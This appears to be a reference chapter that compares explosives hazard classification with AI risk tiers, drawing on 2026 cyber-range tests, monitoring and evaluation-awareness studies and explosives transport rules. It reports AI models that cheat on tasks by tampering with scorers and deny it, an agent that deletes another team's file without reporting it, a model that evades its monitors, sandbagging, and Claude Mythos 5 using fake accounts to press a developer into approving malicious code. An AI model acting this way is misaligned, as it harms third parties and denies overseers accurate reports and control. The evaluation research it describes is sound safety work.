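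The contrast between classifying by kind and classifying by severity is not absolute. Burning time, which separates Division 1.3 from 1.4, works as a measure of severity, and OpenAI's Critical rating partly describes a new kind of threat. Even so, the emergency team at a bank, an AI equivalent of a fire crew, would learn little from "Critical in cybersecurity" about what an attack would look like.

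### Which features of harm matter

Four features could define hazard divisions for AI models, as mass explosion, projection and fire do for explosives. They are how many targets the harm reaches at once, how fast it happens, whether it spreads by itself, and whether responders can interrupt it.

The number of targets is worth recording because a model that helps to break into one hospital's network does a different kind of damage from one that finds a flaw in software used by thousands of hospitals. The first resembles a flying fragment, which is deadly only to what it hits.

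Speed alone is a misleading measure of hazard. A new pandemic would take months to do most of its damage, but vaccines also take months, and the disease could easily spread faster than people are vaccinated. An attack that takes down a small company's website in a second does much less harm.

Spread is the most obvious counterpart to fire, but testing for spread alone has the same weakness as testing for deflagration. Black powder burns, yet it belongs in the mass explosion division because it burns so fast. In January 2003 the Slammer worm, a program that copied itself between computers, reached most vulnerable machines within ten minutes, with the number of infected computers initially doubling about every 8.5 seconds. It spread step by step, but so fast that for anyone trying to stop it the harm was close to simultaneous. Harm that doesn't spread can also be interrupted. Anthrax rarely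 passes from person to person, so an airborne release exposes its victims at the start, but prompt antibiotics can save many of them.

Whether responders can interrupt the harm is the best single feature for defining divisions, because it depends on both how fast the harm occurs and how long responders need to notice the attack and act. OpenAI uses a related test to choose which domains to track, counting a harm only if people feel it immediately or have no feasible way to remedy it. OpenAI applies this test to whole domains, but the test could also separate models within a domain.

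### An illustrative scheme

The four divisions below are this reference's own, and no regulator or developer uses them. Classification starts from the assumption that someone has already misused the model, or that it has already acted harmfully without being asked, just as testers in the bonfire test light the fire themselves.

Testers would simulate one attack and estimate its unchecked harm and its early harm. Unchecked harm is the total harm if nobody intervenes. Early harm is the harm that has happened, or can no longer be prevented, by the time a standard response takes effect. The limit for each would be 50 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion of damage. California's SB 53 uses these figures in its definition of catastrophic risk.

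| Division | What happens | Criterion | Closest explosives division |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass harm | Serious harm occurs before responders can stop it | Early harm is over the limit | 1.1 |
| Interruptible harm | Serious harm builds up, usually by spreading, but responders can stop it partway | Unchecked harm is over the limit, but early harm is not | 1.3 |
| Targeted harm | A chosen person or organisation suffers badly, but the total stays small | Unchecked harm is within the limit, but someone dies or an essential service stops | 1.2 |
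| Limited harm | Any damage is minor | None of the above | 1.4 |

Testers would check for mass harm first, then for less severe hazards in descending order. Interruptible harm corresponds to Division 1.3. Fireworks that burn one after another give people time to get away and firefighters time to protect what is nearby. A model in this division could also help cause a disaster, but only slowly enough for responders to have a realistic chance of stopping it.

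The scheme still depends partly on severity, since the threshold determines which harms count as serious. A threshold of 50 deaths is as arbitrary as a burning time of 35 seconds, but developers would likewise know it in advance.

### A simulated attack

Suppose that an attacker uses a model to break into organisations on a simulated network. Each break-in causes $1 million of damage and gives the attacker a base from which to reach others. If the number of victims starts at one and doubles every d hours, the number after t hours is:

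N = 2^(t/d)

An unchecked attack would reach all 10,000 organisations in the network and do $10 billion of damage, well over the limit. The standard response stops the attack after 48 hours. If the number of victims doubles every six hours, the attack will have reached 256 organisations by then and done $256 million of damage, so the model belongs in the interruptible division. If the number doubles every four hours, the attack will have reached 4,096 organisations and done about $4.1 billion of damage, so the model belongs in the mass harm division.

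The boundary is where the attack reaches 1,000 organisations in exactly 48 hours:

d = 48 / log₂(1,000) ≈ 4.8 hours

A modest increase in speed can therefore change the division, even if the model attacks the same network in the same way. The boundary also depends on how long responders need. If they needed only 24 hours, it would be a doubling time of 2.4 hours.

Real attacks would not follow such a smooth curve, because they slow down when easy targets run out and some victims matter far more than others. But testers could record what determines the result: how many simulated targets the attack reached and when, whether each new target needed further human effort, when the first alarm sounded, and when the damage stopped. Someone who was not at the test could check these records against the logs, much as an inspector can check the dents in a witness screen.

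### Stopping the model and stopping the harm

Switching off a model does not always stop what it has started. A self-copying program keeps running after the model that wrote it goes offline, and no off switch can stop a pathogen. The standard response must therefore count as successful only when the harm stops.

The response time also depends on who holds the model. For its own research systems, OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes after its monitors flag a concern. For the most serious alerts, staff are then expected to pause the activity unless they establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. If that hour were the whole response time and pausing the activity stopped the harm, the boundary in the simulated attack would be a doubling time of about six minutes. A thief who copied the weights would run them without these monitors, so the longer response time would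 apply. The same model could then be in the interruptible division as a monitored configuration and in the mass harm division as a set of weights.

The monitored configuration would merit a milder division only if the monitors worked against an attack designed to avoid them. OpenAI found that Astra could sometimes evade its internal monitors when testers asked it to carry out certain sabotage tasks.

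### How existing thresholds would fit

Some current thresholds are easy to translate into hazard divisions. Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons concerns events with consequences comparable to or worse than those of COVID-19. A model that could enable a team to complete such a weapon would be in the mass harm division, because no plausible response would keep the toll below 50.

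Astra's Critical rating is harder to translate into a hazard division. In one of OpenAI's expert assessments, the model built a chain of exploits that escaped a browser's protective sandbox and ran commands on the underlying computer. This is strong evidence that Astra can break into a well-defended machine, but it does not establish how many machines Astra could reach before anyone noticed, which is the information needed to assign a division. Two models could therefore both deserve a Critical rating but belong in different divisions.

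AI self-improvement does not fit these divisions at all, because a model that speeds up research has no immediate victims. According to OpenAI, the danger is that new capabilities may emerge faster than a developer can find and control their risks. A scheme could use a separate mark for this danger, which is a reason to classify the next model sooner.

The scheme would also miss slow, scattered harms. Caputo and colleagues cite damage to public information and to fundamental rights as harms that seem inherently hard to quantify. Regulators concerned about such harms would need other rules, just as they would need more than a Division 1.3 label to tell whether a chemical causes cancer.

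### Models with more than one hazard

A model may be dangerous in one domain and mild in another. The UN rules deal with a similar problem, because many chemicals have several hazards. Methanol, for example, is flammable and poisonous. The rules classify it as a flammable liquid with toxicity as a subsidiary hazard, and the package carries a label for each hazard.

When a product has more than one hazard, rules of precedence determine which is primary. For many combinations, classifiers look this up in a table. Explosiveness is one of the hazards that almost always take precedence, so a poisonous explosive goes in Class 1 and its toxicity becomes the subsidiary hazard. For example, some tear gas ammunition is in Division 1.3, with extra labels for toxic and corrosive contents.

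The simplest AI counterpart is a single label based on the model's worst domain, which is how Toh and Jain choose a tier. This suits a cloud company that stores weights, since the company has to protect the whole file whichever part of the model's knowledge a thief wants. It suits users less well. If a model is in the mass harm division for cybersecurity and the limited division for biology, a single label could make a biology laboratory take precautions unrelated to its work. A single label would also give developers less reason to reduce the other hazards, because only the worst one would affect it.

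The alternative is a profile with a separate result for each domain. Anthropic's thresholds and OpenAI's ratings already work roughly this way. A profile is more accurate, but four divisions in three domains give 64 possible combinations, and few people would remember what each one required. The explosives system has only 35 codes, each combining a division with a compatibility group.

A profile can also make the hazards look independent when they are not. OpenAI warns that a model that has strong cyber skills and can act alone for long periods might get around its technical safeguards. OpenAI could then lose its ability to track and limit every other risk. The danger comes from the combination, as it can when a small amount of a Division 1.1 explosive is placed among fireworks.

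The methanol approach is a reasonable compromise. The label would name the worst division and its domain, then list any other domain rated above limited harm, such as "mass harm (cyber), interruptible harm (biology)". The detailed results would go in the accompanying documents. Testers would also have to run scenarios that combine domains.

The AI divisions need an order of precedence. When a vehicle carries explosives from several divisions, the road rules treat 1.1 as the most dangerous, followed by 1.5, 1.2, 1.3, 1.6 and 1.4, so projection (1.2) ranks above fire (1.3). For AI, it makes more sense to rank interruptible harm above targeted harm, because interruptible harm becomes mass harm if responders are late.

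### Whether the hazard lies in the model

The main objection to the comparison is that an explosive's hazard lies in the product, while the harm from misusing a model depends on its users and on society's defences. A box of fireworks burns in much the same way whoever lights it. But a model's answer that gives a novice the missing step may be useless to a virologist who already knows it, and an attack that closes one hospital may barely disrupt another with good backups. A label on the model alone therefore seems to describe very little of the hazard.

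Defenders of capability thresholds can reply that the thresholds are meant to classify the model alone, since developers hold the user and the surroundings fixed. OpenAI's High threshold for biology concerns the help a model gives to novices with a basic technical background, compared with the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons is defined for a team with millions of dollars, compared with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. These fixed conditions serve the same purpose as the standard detonator and standard fire in the UN tests. Real attackers differ from the hypothetical team, as real fires differ from the test bonfire, but two models measured against the same team can still be compared.

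The explosives divisions are also less purely a description of the product than the objection implies. The Dutch idea of basing some limits on firefighters' clothing, for example, takes society's defences into account. So does the standard response in the illustrative scheme, which a committee would fix for each edition and revise occasionally, so that a model's division did not change every time a company hired more security staff.

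The reply does not cover every existing threshold. Anthropic's sabotage threshold applies to AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets, so the same weights could be above it inside a major AI company and below it in a school. Google DeepMind's thresholds refer to added harm, which depends on the world as well as the model. A division for the weights would have to specify the access and surroundings, or leave such cases to the label on the configuration.

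Comparisons with a fixed baseline also go out of date. A model can remain far ahead of what was available in 2021 while adding little to what an attacker can already get, so its label would be a poor guide to how much a new restriction would achieve.

The largest omission is how often people will try to misuse the model, and how often they will succeed. The expected harm in a year is roughly:

attempts × chance of success × harm per success

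A hazard division mainly describes the last term. If ten times as many people try, the expected harm rises tenfold and the division stays the same. For this reason, Caputo and colleagues argue that risk tiers should account for users' abilities and the wider environment, and suggest that public AI safety institutes supply information that developers lack. They also note that capability tests give only a lower bound on a model's capabilities, and can miss risks when a model is strong in some skills and weak in others.

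A scheme could give each model a hazard division and each of its deployments a risk tier. The division would stay the same across deployments, while the tier would depend on the users and safeguards. Planners are already supposed to treat explosives this way, taking the division as fixed and deciding about storage site by site.

Even then, a label of interruptible harm would be valid only where someone could provide the standard response. A country without a capable cyber emergency team might need several days to stop an attack that the standard response would be expected to stop in two. A correctly labelled model could cause mass harm there, as the correctly labelled waterfall fireworks did in a closed steel container.

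## Testing an AI model to find its division

Tests for AI hazard divisions would follow roughly the same order as tests for explosives, in which the tester prepares the product, sets it off, measures what happens and compares the measurement with a limit. AI testers already do the equivalent of each step, but their tasks, conditions and limits differ from one tester to another, so their results are hard to turn into a common label.

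### How a tester would place a model

The tester first chooses a configuration. To label the weights, the tester uses the reference configuration, with the safeguards off and the tools a capable thief would have. To label a product that customers use, the tester leaves the safeguards on and tries to defeat them.

Testers then try to bring out the most a model can do, which is called elicitation. They rewrite the instructions, connect the model to software for running programs and keeping notes, give it more computing time, and let it retry after failing. They may also train it further on similar tasks. Explosives testers use a standard detonator for much the same purpose, but AI testers have no standard amount of effort.

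The tester then runs a fixed set of tasks several times, records what the model achieved and how long it took, and compares the result with a cut-off chosen beforehand.

A model can look very different with its safeguards on and off. OpenAI tested its Astra model with requests designed to get around its refusals to help with disallowed cyber tasks. Astra refused 91.5% of them, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. Astra was therefore harder to misuse, even though it is much better at hacking.

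A refusal rate can be misleading, though, because a user can try again. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of a security startup's tests, gives the chance that a single attempt to get help with chemical weapons will break through a model's safeguards. For GPT-6.2 Astra, a later version of the model, it is 1.4%. If every attempt had the same independent chance, the probability of at least one success in 50 attempts would be:

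1 − 0.986⁵⁰ ≈ 0.51

Real attempts are not independent, because users learn from their failures and a developer can close a suspicious account. Still, a cut-off for safeguards needs to include the number of attempts the tester must make.

### The Zero Energy test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests frontier models before and after release. It builds cyber ranges, simulated computer networks that a model tries to take over. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a range with weak defences and a deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) gives the results for a harder range.

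Zero Energy simulates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it, with help from the security firm SpecterOps and a design review by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. AISI did not plant a way in. Each model started without login credentials, had no internet access, and was told only to gain administrative control of the company's research systems. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards.

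Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, gives the median times and costs.

| Model | Result | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Solved all 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Solved all 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every run | | |

An unrelated fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that the five months of human work some news coverage contrasted with those five hours went into building the test. AISI did not measure how long human attackers would have taken.

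Twelve successes in a row are strong evidence about this range. If GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate were below about 78%, a run of twelve would happen less than 5% of the time.

The failure of GPT-5.6 Sol is harder to interpret. OpenAI had released it only in July, and AISI accepts that it might have succeeded with more time, a larger budget or different instructions. Another set of tests, which the security firm Irregular ran with OpenAI, suggests a smaller gap. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges (38%) and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 (15%). This is a large improvement, but the older model could already solve some of the challenges and the newer one still failed most of them. A single hard test with one pass mark can make steady progress look like a sudden jump.

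### Support for the Critical rating

OpenAI had rated both Astra models Critical in cybersecurity and GPT-5.6 Sol only High. AISI's results are consistent with these ratings. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI said its results support the Critical rating for both Astra models.

Zero Energy mainly tests whether a model can carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from start to finish, given only a high-level goal. This is one half of OpenAI's definition of Critical. AISI reported that the Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, behavior it had not seen in its earlier ranges. The other half of the definition concerns flaws in many real systems, so a test on one simulated network cannot show whether the models meet it.

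### Which division the result supports

The illustrative scheme needs two figures that AISI did not set out to measure: the total harm from an unchecked attack, and the harm done before responders can stop it. Taken alone, the loss of one research company's network kills nobody and stops no essential service, so the scheme would put that result in the limited harm division. That division is plainly wrong for a model that can do this repeatedly and without help. Classifying the model from this one result would be like classifying an explosive by setting off one package and never testing a stack.

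A rough calculation shows what is missing. Assume, as in the simulated attack used to illustrate the scheme, that each break-in causes $1 million of damage, that 10,000 organisations are within reach, and that responders stop everything after 48 hours. Suppose also that the model uses each captured network to attack one more, and that every attack takes the median 15.4 hours. The number of victims after 48 hours is then:

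2^(48/15.4) ≈ 8.7

The damage by then is about $9 million, far below the $1 billion limit, although an unchecked attack would eventually exceed that limit. The model would be in the interruptible harm division. It would stay there even if every attack were as quick as the fastest run, which gives about 530 victims.

But an attacker with a copy of the weights and enough computers could start 2,000 attacks at once instead of waiting for one to spread. If real networks were like Zero Energy, half of the attacks would succeed within 15.4 hours and cause $1 billion of damage. At the median cost, all 2,000 would cost about $336,000. The same test result would then support the mass harm division.

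Neither calculation is a forecast, because real networks differ and the first victims would probably alert others. But the calculations show that the number of attacks a person can run at once may matter more than the speed of each one, so a test for hazard divisions would have to measure both.

### The missing defenders and the set-up error

The 48-hour response in both calculations is an assumption, because Zero Energy had automated protection but no security team to notice an alarm or disconnect a computer. A good team might have stopped a 15-hour attack in the first hour or seen nothing until it was over. The boundary between interruptible and mass harm depends on which of these is more likely, and AISI's result does not show which.

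AISI also misconfigured the network, which gave the models more access to internal systems than intended. The models still had no login credentials, but they effectively started with a foothold in the network. The result is therefore good evidence about what the models can do inside a network, but weaker evidence about whether they can get into one.

This matters for the division because starting 2,000 attacks would take a huge amount of work if a person had to obtain a foothold in each company. The error also slightly weakens the support for the Critical rating, since OpenAI's definition requires an attack from start to finish. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

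Other differences from a real company's network could have made the attack easier or harder. AISI had turned off one Windows security feature for technical reasons, and the software lacked the latest updates, which may have helped the models. The network was also small, with no cloud services and no real users, so the models had fewer ways in but less to navigate.

A tester who had to assign a division today would need a rule for missing test results. For explosives that are too expensive to test, Germany proposed assuming the most dangerous conceivable division. The same rule would put the Astra weights in the mass harm division until someone ran the test with defenders. That may be too severe, but it would give OpenAI a reason to pay for the test.

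### How the set-up changes the score

ARC-AGI-3 is a reasoning test in which a model must figure out how unfamiliar, game-like puzzles work. ARC Prize, the organisation behind it, verified a score of 100% for GPT-6.2 Astra in a set-up adapted for OpenAI's models. The model scored 70.3% on the standard set-up, according to ARC Prize results quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026).

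The difference between set-ups is large enough to change a ranking. Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (November 2026) gives Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 79% on the standard set-up, ahead of Astra's 70.3% on the same set-up but well behind the 100% Astra scored on one adapted for it. A fair comparison of the two models at their best would also need a set-up adapted for Fable.

The standard set-up gives every model the same conditions, so it is the natural choice for comparing products. The adapted set-up is more informative for classifying a hazard, because a serious attacker would also adapt the tools to the model. An AI tester should run both, publish both scores and base the division on the higher one, just as an explosives tester looks for the worst realistic result.

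Small changes to the model can matter too, although their effects are easy to confuse with luck. According to the news report *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, while the earlier version completed it in three of ten. If the two versions were equally good, a gap at least this large, in either direction, would still appear in about a quarter of such comparisons. The newer version was probably better, because it also completed a second range, an industrial control system that no earlier model had beaten, but the ten runs of The Last Ones could not have established this alone.

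### Why a low score is weak evidence

A model that takes over a test network without cheating has shown that it can, but lack of ability is only one of several possible explanations for a failure.

The testers may not have tried hard enough to show what the model can do. AISI describes its Zero Energy results as "a floor, not a ceiling", and notes that better supporting software, a bigger budget or a human guiding the model could improve them. It did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. These doubts apply much more to a model that lost than to one that won every time.

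The testers may also have stopped too soon. A model that succeeds on average once in 20 attempts has a 54% chance of failing 12 times in a row. An attacker who could make 60 attempts with the same model would have about a 95% chance of at least one success.

Some tests are too easy to show the limits of a model's abilities. Before Claude Mythos 5 was released in June, METR (2026) ran the model on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, hoping to set a quick upper limit on what it could do. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model tested by METR had solved before, and METR could not set the limit. METR concluded, based partly on a small amount of information from Anthropic, that the model probably could not automate long research projects reliably.

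METR was in a similar position when it assessed Mythos 5.2 in September. It judged the model a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, based mainly on one task and on what Anthropic disclosed in a questionnaire and an interview (METR, 2026). Explosives testers can see for themselves whether the box exploded, but outside testers of AI models depend increasingly on the developer once a model is too capable for the available tests.

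A model might also underperform deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. In December 2025, AISI published a comparison of ten methods for detecting it, tested on models that researchers had trained to hide their abilities. Retraining that targeted refusals did not restore the hidden performance, and neither did retraining on tasks where the models were not holding back. Sandbagging that arose by itself could be harder to detect than this artificial kind, or easier if the model reasoned openly about what it was doing.

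### When a model recognises the test

Fireworks burn the same way whether or not they are being tested, but AI models can often tell a test from real work, an ability known as evaluation awareness. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

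A model can consider the possibility and carry on as before, so the 96% figure does not mean that the model behaved differently in 96% of cases. Anthropic used a measure closer to behaviour. It examined the model's internal activity with specialised tools and asked a judge model to score each test transcript. The judge linked signs of awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 35% for Mythos 5.1.

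cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how the model's behaviour changed, in either direction or size. This is a fair criticism, because a tester cannot correct a result without knowing which way it is wrong. One way to estimate the effect would be to suppress the internal signs of awareness and repeat the test, or to compare the results with what the model does in ordinary use.

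A model's awareness that it is being tested is a bigger problem for tests of behaviour than for tests of ability. Astra could not have taken over Zero Energy merely by realising that it was in a test, but a model that behaves well because it expects to be watched can pass a behaviour test and still be unsafe.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

A company's case for safety can rely heavily on weak evidence of this kind. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers the risk that its models could cause catastrophic harm by acting on aims their developers did not intend (misalignment). Anthropic judged this risk to be low as of July, but listed as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes.

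Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed this argument for METR. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because of the models' limited capabilities rather than Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

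METR worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describes its review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto publication but redacted nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues say they changed no conclusions during Anthropic's review of their work.

Their reasoning makes it harder to justify a mild label on the basis of low capability. If the models are safe mainly because of what they cannot do, the case for their safety depends on showing that they cannot do it, and a model's failure in tests is poor evidence of that. The case is also unlikely to hold for long, since each new model is likely to be more capable.

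### What a model can do and what it tends to do

Zero Energy is a capability test because AISI told the models to attack and tested whether they could. A propensity test instead measures what a model tends to do when nobody has asked for anything harmful.

In Gray Swan's cheating test, launched with its tracker in December 2026, testers give models ordinary tasks and count the runs in which a model cheats, for instance by tampering with the program that scores its work. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. In one scenario, a model that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report the deletion.

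The table combines rates from Gray Swan with rates from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the results.

| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest cheating rate in the test and solved AISI's hardest range every time, so a well-behaved model can still be extremely hazardous if misused. A model that cheats constantly may be too weak to do much damage. A single score combining cheating rate with range performance would hide both possibilities.

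Tests for an AI hazard division should put capability first, because the division assumes that the misuse or harmful act happens. Propensity affects how often the model will start something harmful unasked, so it is part of the risk. It should matter a great deal to a hospital that gives a model access to its files. Even a rate of 0.8% would mean 80 incidents in 10,000 tasks if it carried over from the test to ordinary work, though most would be minor. Propensity would hardly matter to a thief who wants to use the weights for an attack.

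The explosives system makes an exception to this separation in Division 1.5, which covers substances that can explode en masse but are very unlikely to go off by accident. A model with dangerous abilities and an extremely low propensity for unprompted harm might deserve a similar mark. But the mark could cover only such unprompted harm, and the tests for it would have to work even when the model detected signs of a test.

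### When a capability test becomes a propensity test

Testers sometimes learn about propensity by accident. AISI asked Claude Mythos 5, with its safeguards off and internet access on, to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the task in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code.

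Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this is because their training improved or because they are more aware of being tested. The disagreement shows that a good result in a propensity test can be hard to interpret, even for people who have examined the transcripts.

Cheating also distorts capability scores. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. On average they passed 41.5% of the tasks but solved only 26.1% without cheating. Telling them not to cheat lowered the cheating rate, from 33.0% to 8.5% with the strictest instructions. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four models cheated more often under some of the instructions.

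AISI has had the same problem. All five frontier models it checked for cheating on cyber tasks cheated, and most would not admit it when asked, according to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026). AISI treats its counts as lower bounds because its monitor may miss some cases. In one test that AISI accidentally made impossible, a model tried to reach AISI's test systems by running code on an outside service. The attempt set off a security alert but did no damage.

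A high score is therefore reliable only if someone has checked how the model got it. For a hazard label, testers should record successes achieved by cheating separately from legitimate ones, because breaking into the test system is a dangerous ability even though it does not solve the task.

### Keeping the test severe

Zero Energy has several features of a severe test. The safeguards were off, the network was hardened, and a typical GPT-6.2 Astra run used 73.1 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. AISI could have made the test more severe by adding a human expert or better supporting software, either of which a determined attacker might have.

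Safety limits how severe a test can be. AISI used to give models internet access because real attackers have it. After the incident with Mythos 5, it paused its highest-risk cyber tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the changes it made before resuming most of its testing, including tighter internet controls and live monitoring. These were sensible precautions, but a model tested without internet access may do worse than it would for an attacker who gives it access.

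Explosives testers solve this problem with distance and a metre of sand. The nearest AI equivalent would be a sealed network with copies of the websites, software and reference material that an attacker would use. It should also include a trained defending team, because somebody may notice even the most severe realistic attack.

### A standard test that does not wear out

AISI intends to run other companies' models on Zero Energy, which could make it a standard test. All three models tested so far came from OpenAI, so there is no like-for-like comparison between companies yet.

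Standard AI tests also become less useful over time. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test, but only 39.0% on a version that testers had rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. Once a model gets full marks, the test can no longer show how capable it is. A model may also have seen the answers during training. The bonfire test for explosives has neither problem, because an 800°C fire will test next year's fireworks as well as it tests this year's.

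Testers can keep their tasks secret, as Gray Swan does, but then outsiders cannot repeat the test or check whether it is fair. A testing body could instead hold a private set of tasks, replace some of them on a fixed schedule, and publish the old ones. It could run the same few models on both versions to work out how the scores compare. This would be slow and expensive if each new range took five months to build.

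### Repeating the result elsewhere

GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy in every run, so the outcome was highly repeatable within one laboratory. The solving time was less repeatable, with the fastest run taking about a third as long as the median. A cut-off based on speed would need many runs and a rule for whether to use the median or the fastest time. The fastest is probably closer to the explosives practice of classifying by the worst effect.

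To reproduce a result, another laboratory would have to use the same version of the model with the same instructions, tools and budget. Otherwise, a difference in elicitation could look like a difference between models. A published method could specify these conditions, much as the UN's manual specifies the position of the igniter. Two laboratories could then test the same model without seeing each other's results.

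### An agreed cut-off

AI tests differ most from the explosives tests in their cut-offs. OpenAI's definition of Critical uses words such as "many", "hardened" and "novel", and people can reasonably disagree about what these cover. Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated AI research has a similar problem. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on extensive private data and agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the company's models had already crossed the threshold.

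A numerical cut-off would leave less room for this. For example, a model might go in a more severe division if, in at least 5% of runs, it took over any of ten standard networks within 48 hours against a standard defending team.

The rule would also need to state how many failed runs qualify a model for the milder label. To be 95% confident that a model succeeds in fewer than 5% of runs on one network, a tester needs 59 failures in a row. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost on Zero Energy, 59 runs would cost about $10,000 for one network and roughly $100,000 for ten. Any company that trains frontier models could afford this, but the result would hold only for the networks and level of elicitation used in the tests.

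## Setting handling requirements for each division

A hazard label is useful only if it changes what people do. Most handling requirements for explosives depend on their division, compatibility group and quantity, while separate rules cover theft and misuse. Many of these requirements have plausible AI counterparts, but some work only because explosives are heavy, can be used only once and stay where people put them.

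### Packing and documents

A lorry might carry 6-inch display shells, containing 1,000 kilograms of explosive substance in total, from Germany to a store in England. BAM, Germany's federal institute for materials research and testing, has classified some 6-inch shells as 1.3G, where G is the compatibility group for pyrotechnics. The classification gives them the UN number for 1.3G fireworks, 0335, and applies only if they travel in fibreboard boxes.

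Under the 2013 edition of the United Nations text, a fibreboard box's design must have passed a set of packaging tests, and the packer must close the box as its manufacturer instructs. The finished box carries the UN number, the word "fireworks" and an orange diamond marked 1.3G.

The transport document must also give the reference number of the authority's classification. Kombiverkehr's *Dangerous goods*, a freight company's notice, sets out the wording and states that the approval must be available to the carrier and the authority at all times. German and British experts raised the subject at the UN in *Information required on the Dangerous Goods Transport document when transporting fireworks* (2009), which noted that some authorities already issued a unique document for each classification.

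A reference number lets an inspector check whether an authority ever approved the product, although it does not prevent false labels. Such a check would have been useful at Enschede, where the labels on most of the stock understated the hazard.

### What can share the lorry

Before loading, someone has to check that the container is structurally sound and free of residue from earlier cargo. For 1.3G fireworks, the floor also needs a non-metallic surface or covering, presumably to prevent sparks.

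The compatibility group then determines which explosives can be carried together. The UN rules treat explosives as compatible if carrying them together does not significantly increase the chance of an accident or, for a given quantity, the size of its effects. In a note, the UN accepts that transporting each kind separately would be safer, but considers this impractical and uneconomic.

The shells can travel with other 1.3G fireworks. They can also travel with 1.1G fireworks, but the whole load then counts as Division 1.1. They generally cannot share a container with goods from other classes, such as petrol, or with 1.3C gun propellant, even though it is in the same division. Products in group S can travel with almost any other explosives.

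These rules apply to each vehicle or container. HSE's *Carriage, loading, unloading and handling* notes that a lorry and its trailer count as separate vehicles, so goods that cannot share a vehicle may still travel only a few metres apart.

### On the road

Many duties begin at a certain quantity. The table shows the main thresholds for a lorry carrying 1.3G fireworks, measured by the mass of explosive substance in the fireworks.

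| Explosive substance on the lorry | What changes |
|---|---|
| Over 20 kg | The full road rules apply |
| Over 50 kg | The lorry needs supervision or a secure place to park |
| Over 5,000 kg | The carrier needs a better protected type of vehicle and must avoid more tunnels |
| Over 16,000 kg | The load is too big for one lorry |

Hazchem Safety's trade guide *Carriage of fireworks under ADR* gives the 20-kilogram limit, along with a limit of 333 kilograms for the milder 1.4G fireworks. Another trade guide, NextSDS's *ADR Transport Documentation*, gives the tunnel code for the shells.

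At 1,000 kilograms, the consignment is well above the weight at which supervision is required. BAM's *Requirements concerning the carriage of explosive substances and articles (Class 1)* lists the other duties. The driver needs special training for explosives and must keep the load compartment locked. Nobody may smoke or use electronic cigarettes in or near the lorry. Loading in a public place in a built-up area requires special permission. Lorries carrying explosives must stay at least 50 metres apart in a convoy or when they stop to load in a public place, which makes a fire in one less likely to reach the next.

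### How far the store must be from its neighbours

British storage law uses hazard types instead of transport divisions. The type depends on how explosives would behave in a particular store, so a planner cannot simply copy the division number on the box, as planners did at Culemborg. Type 3 covers a fire hazard with minor blast or projection, so it normally matches Division 1.3. We assume that the store in England does not confine the shells enough to put them in a more severe type.

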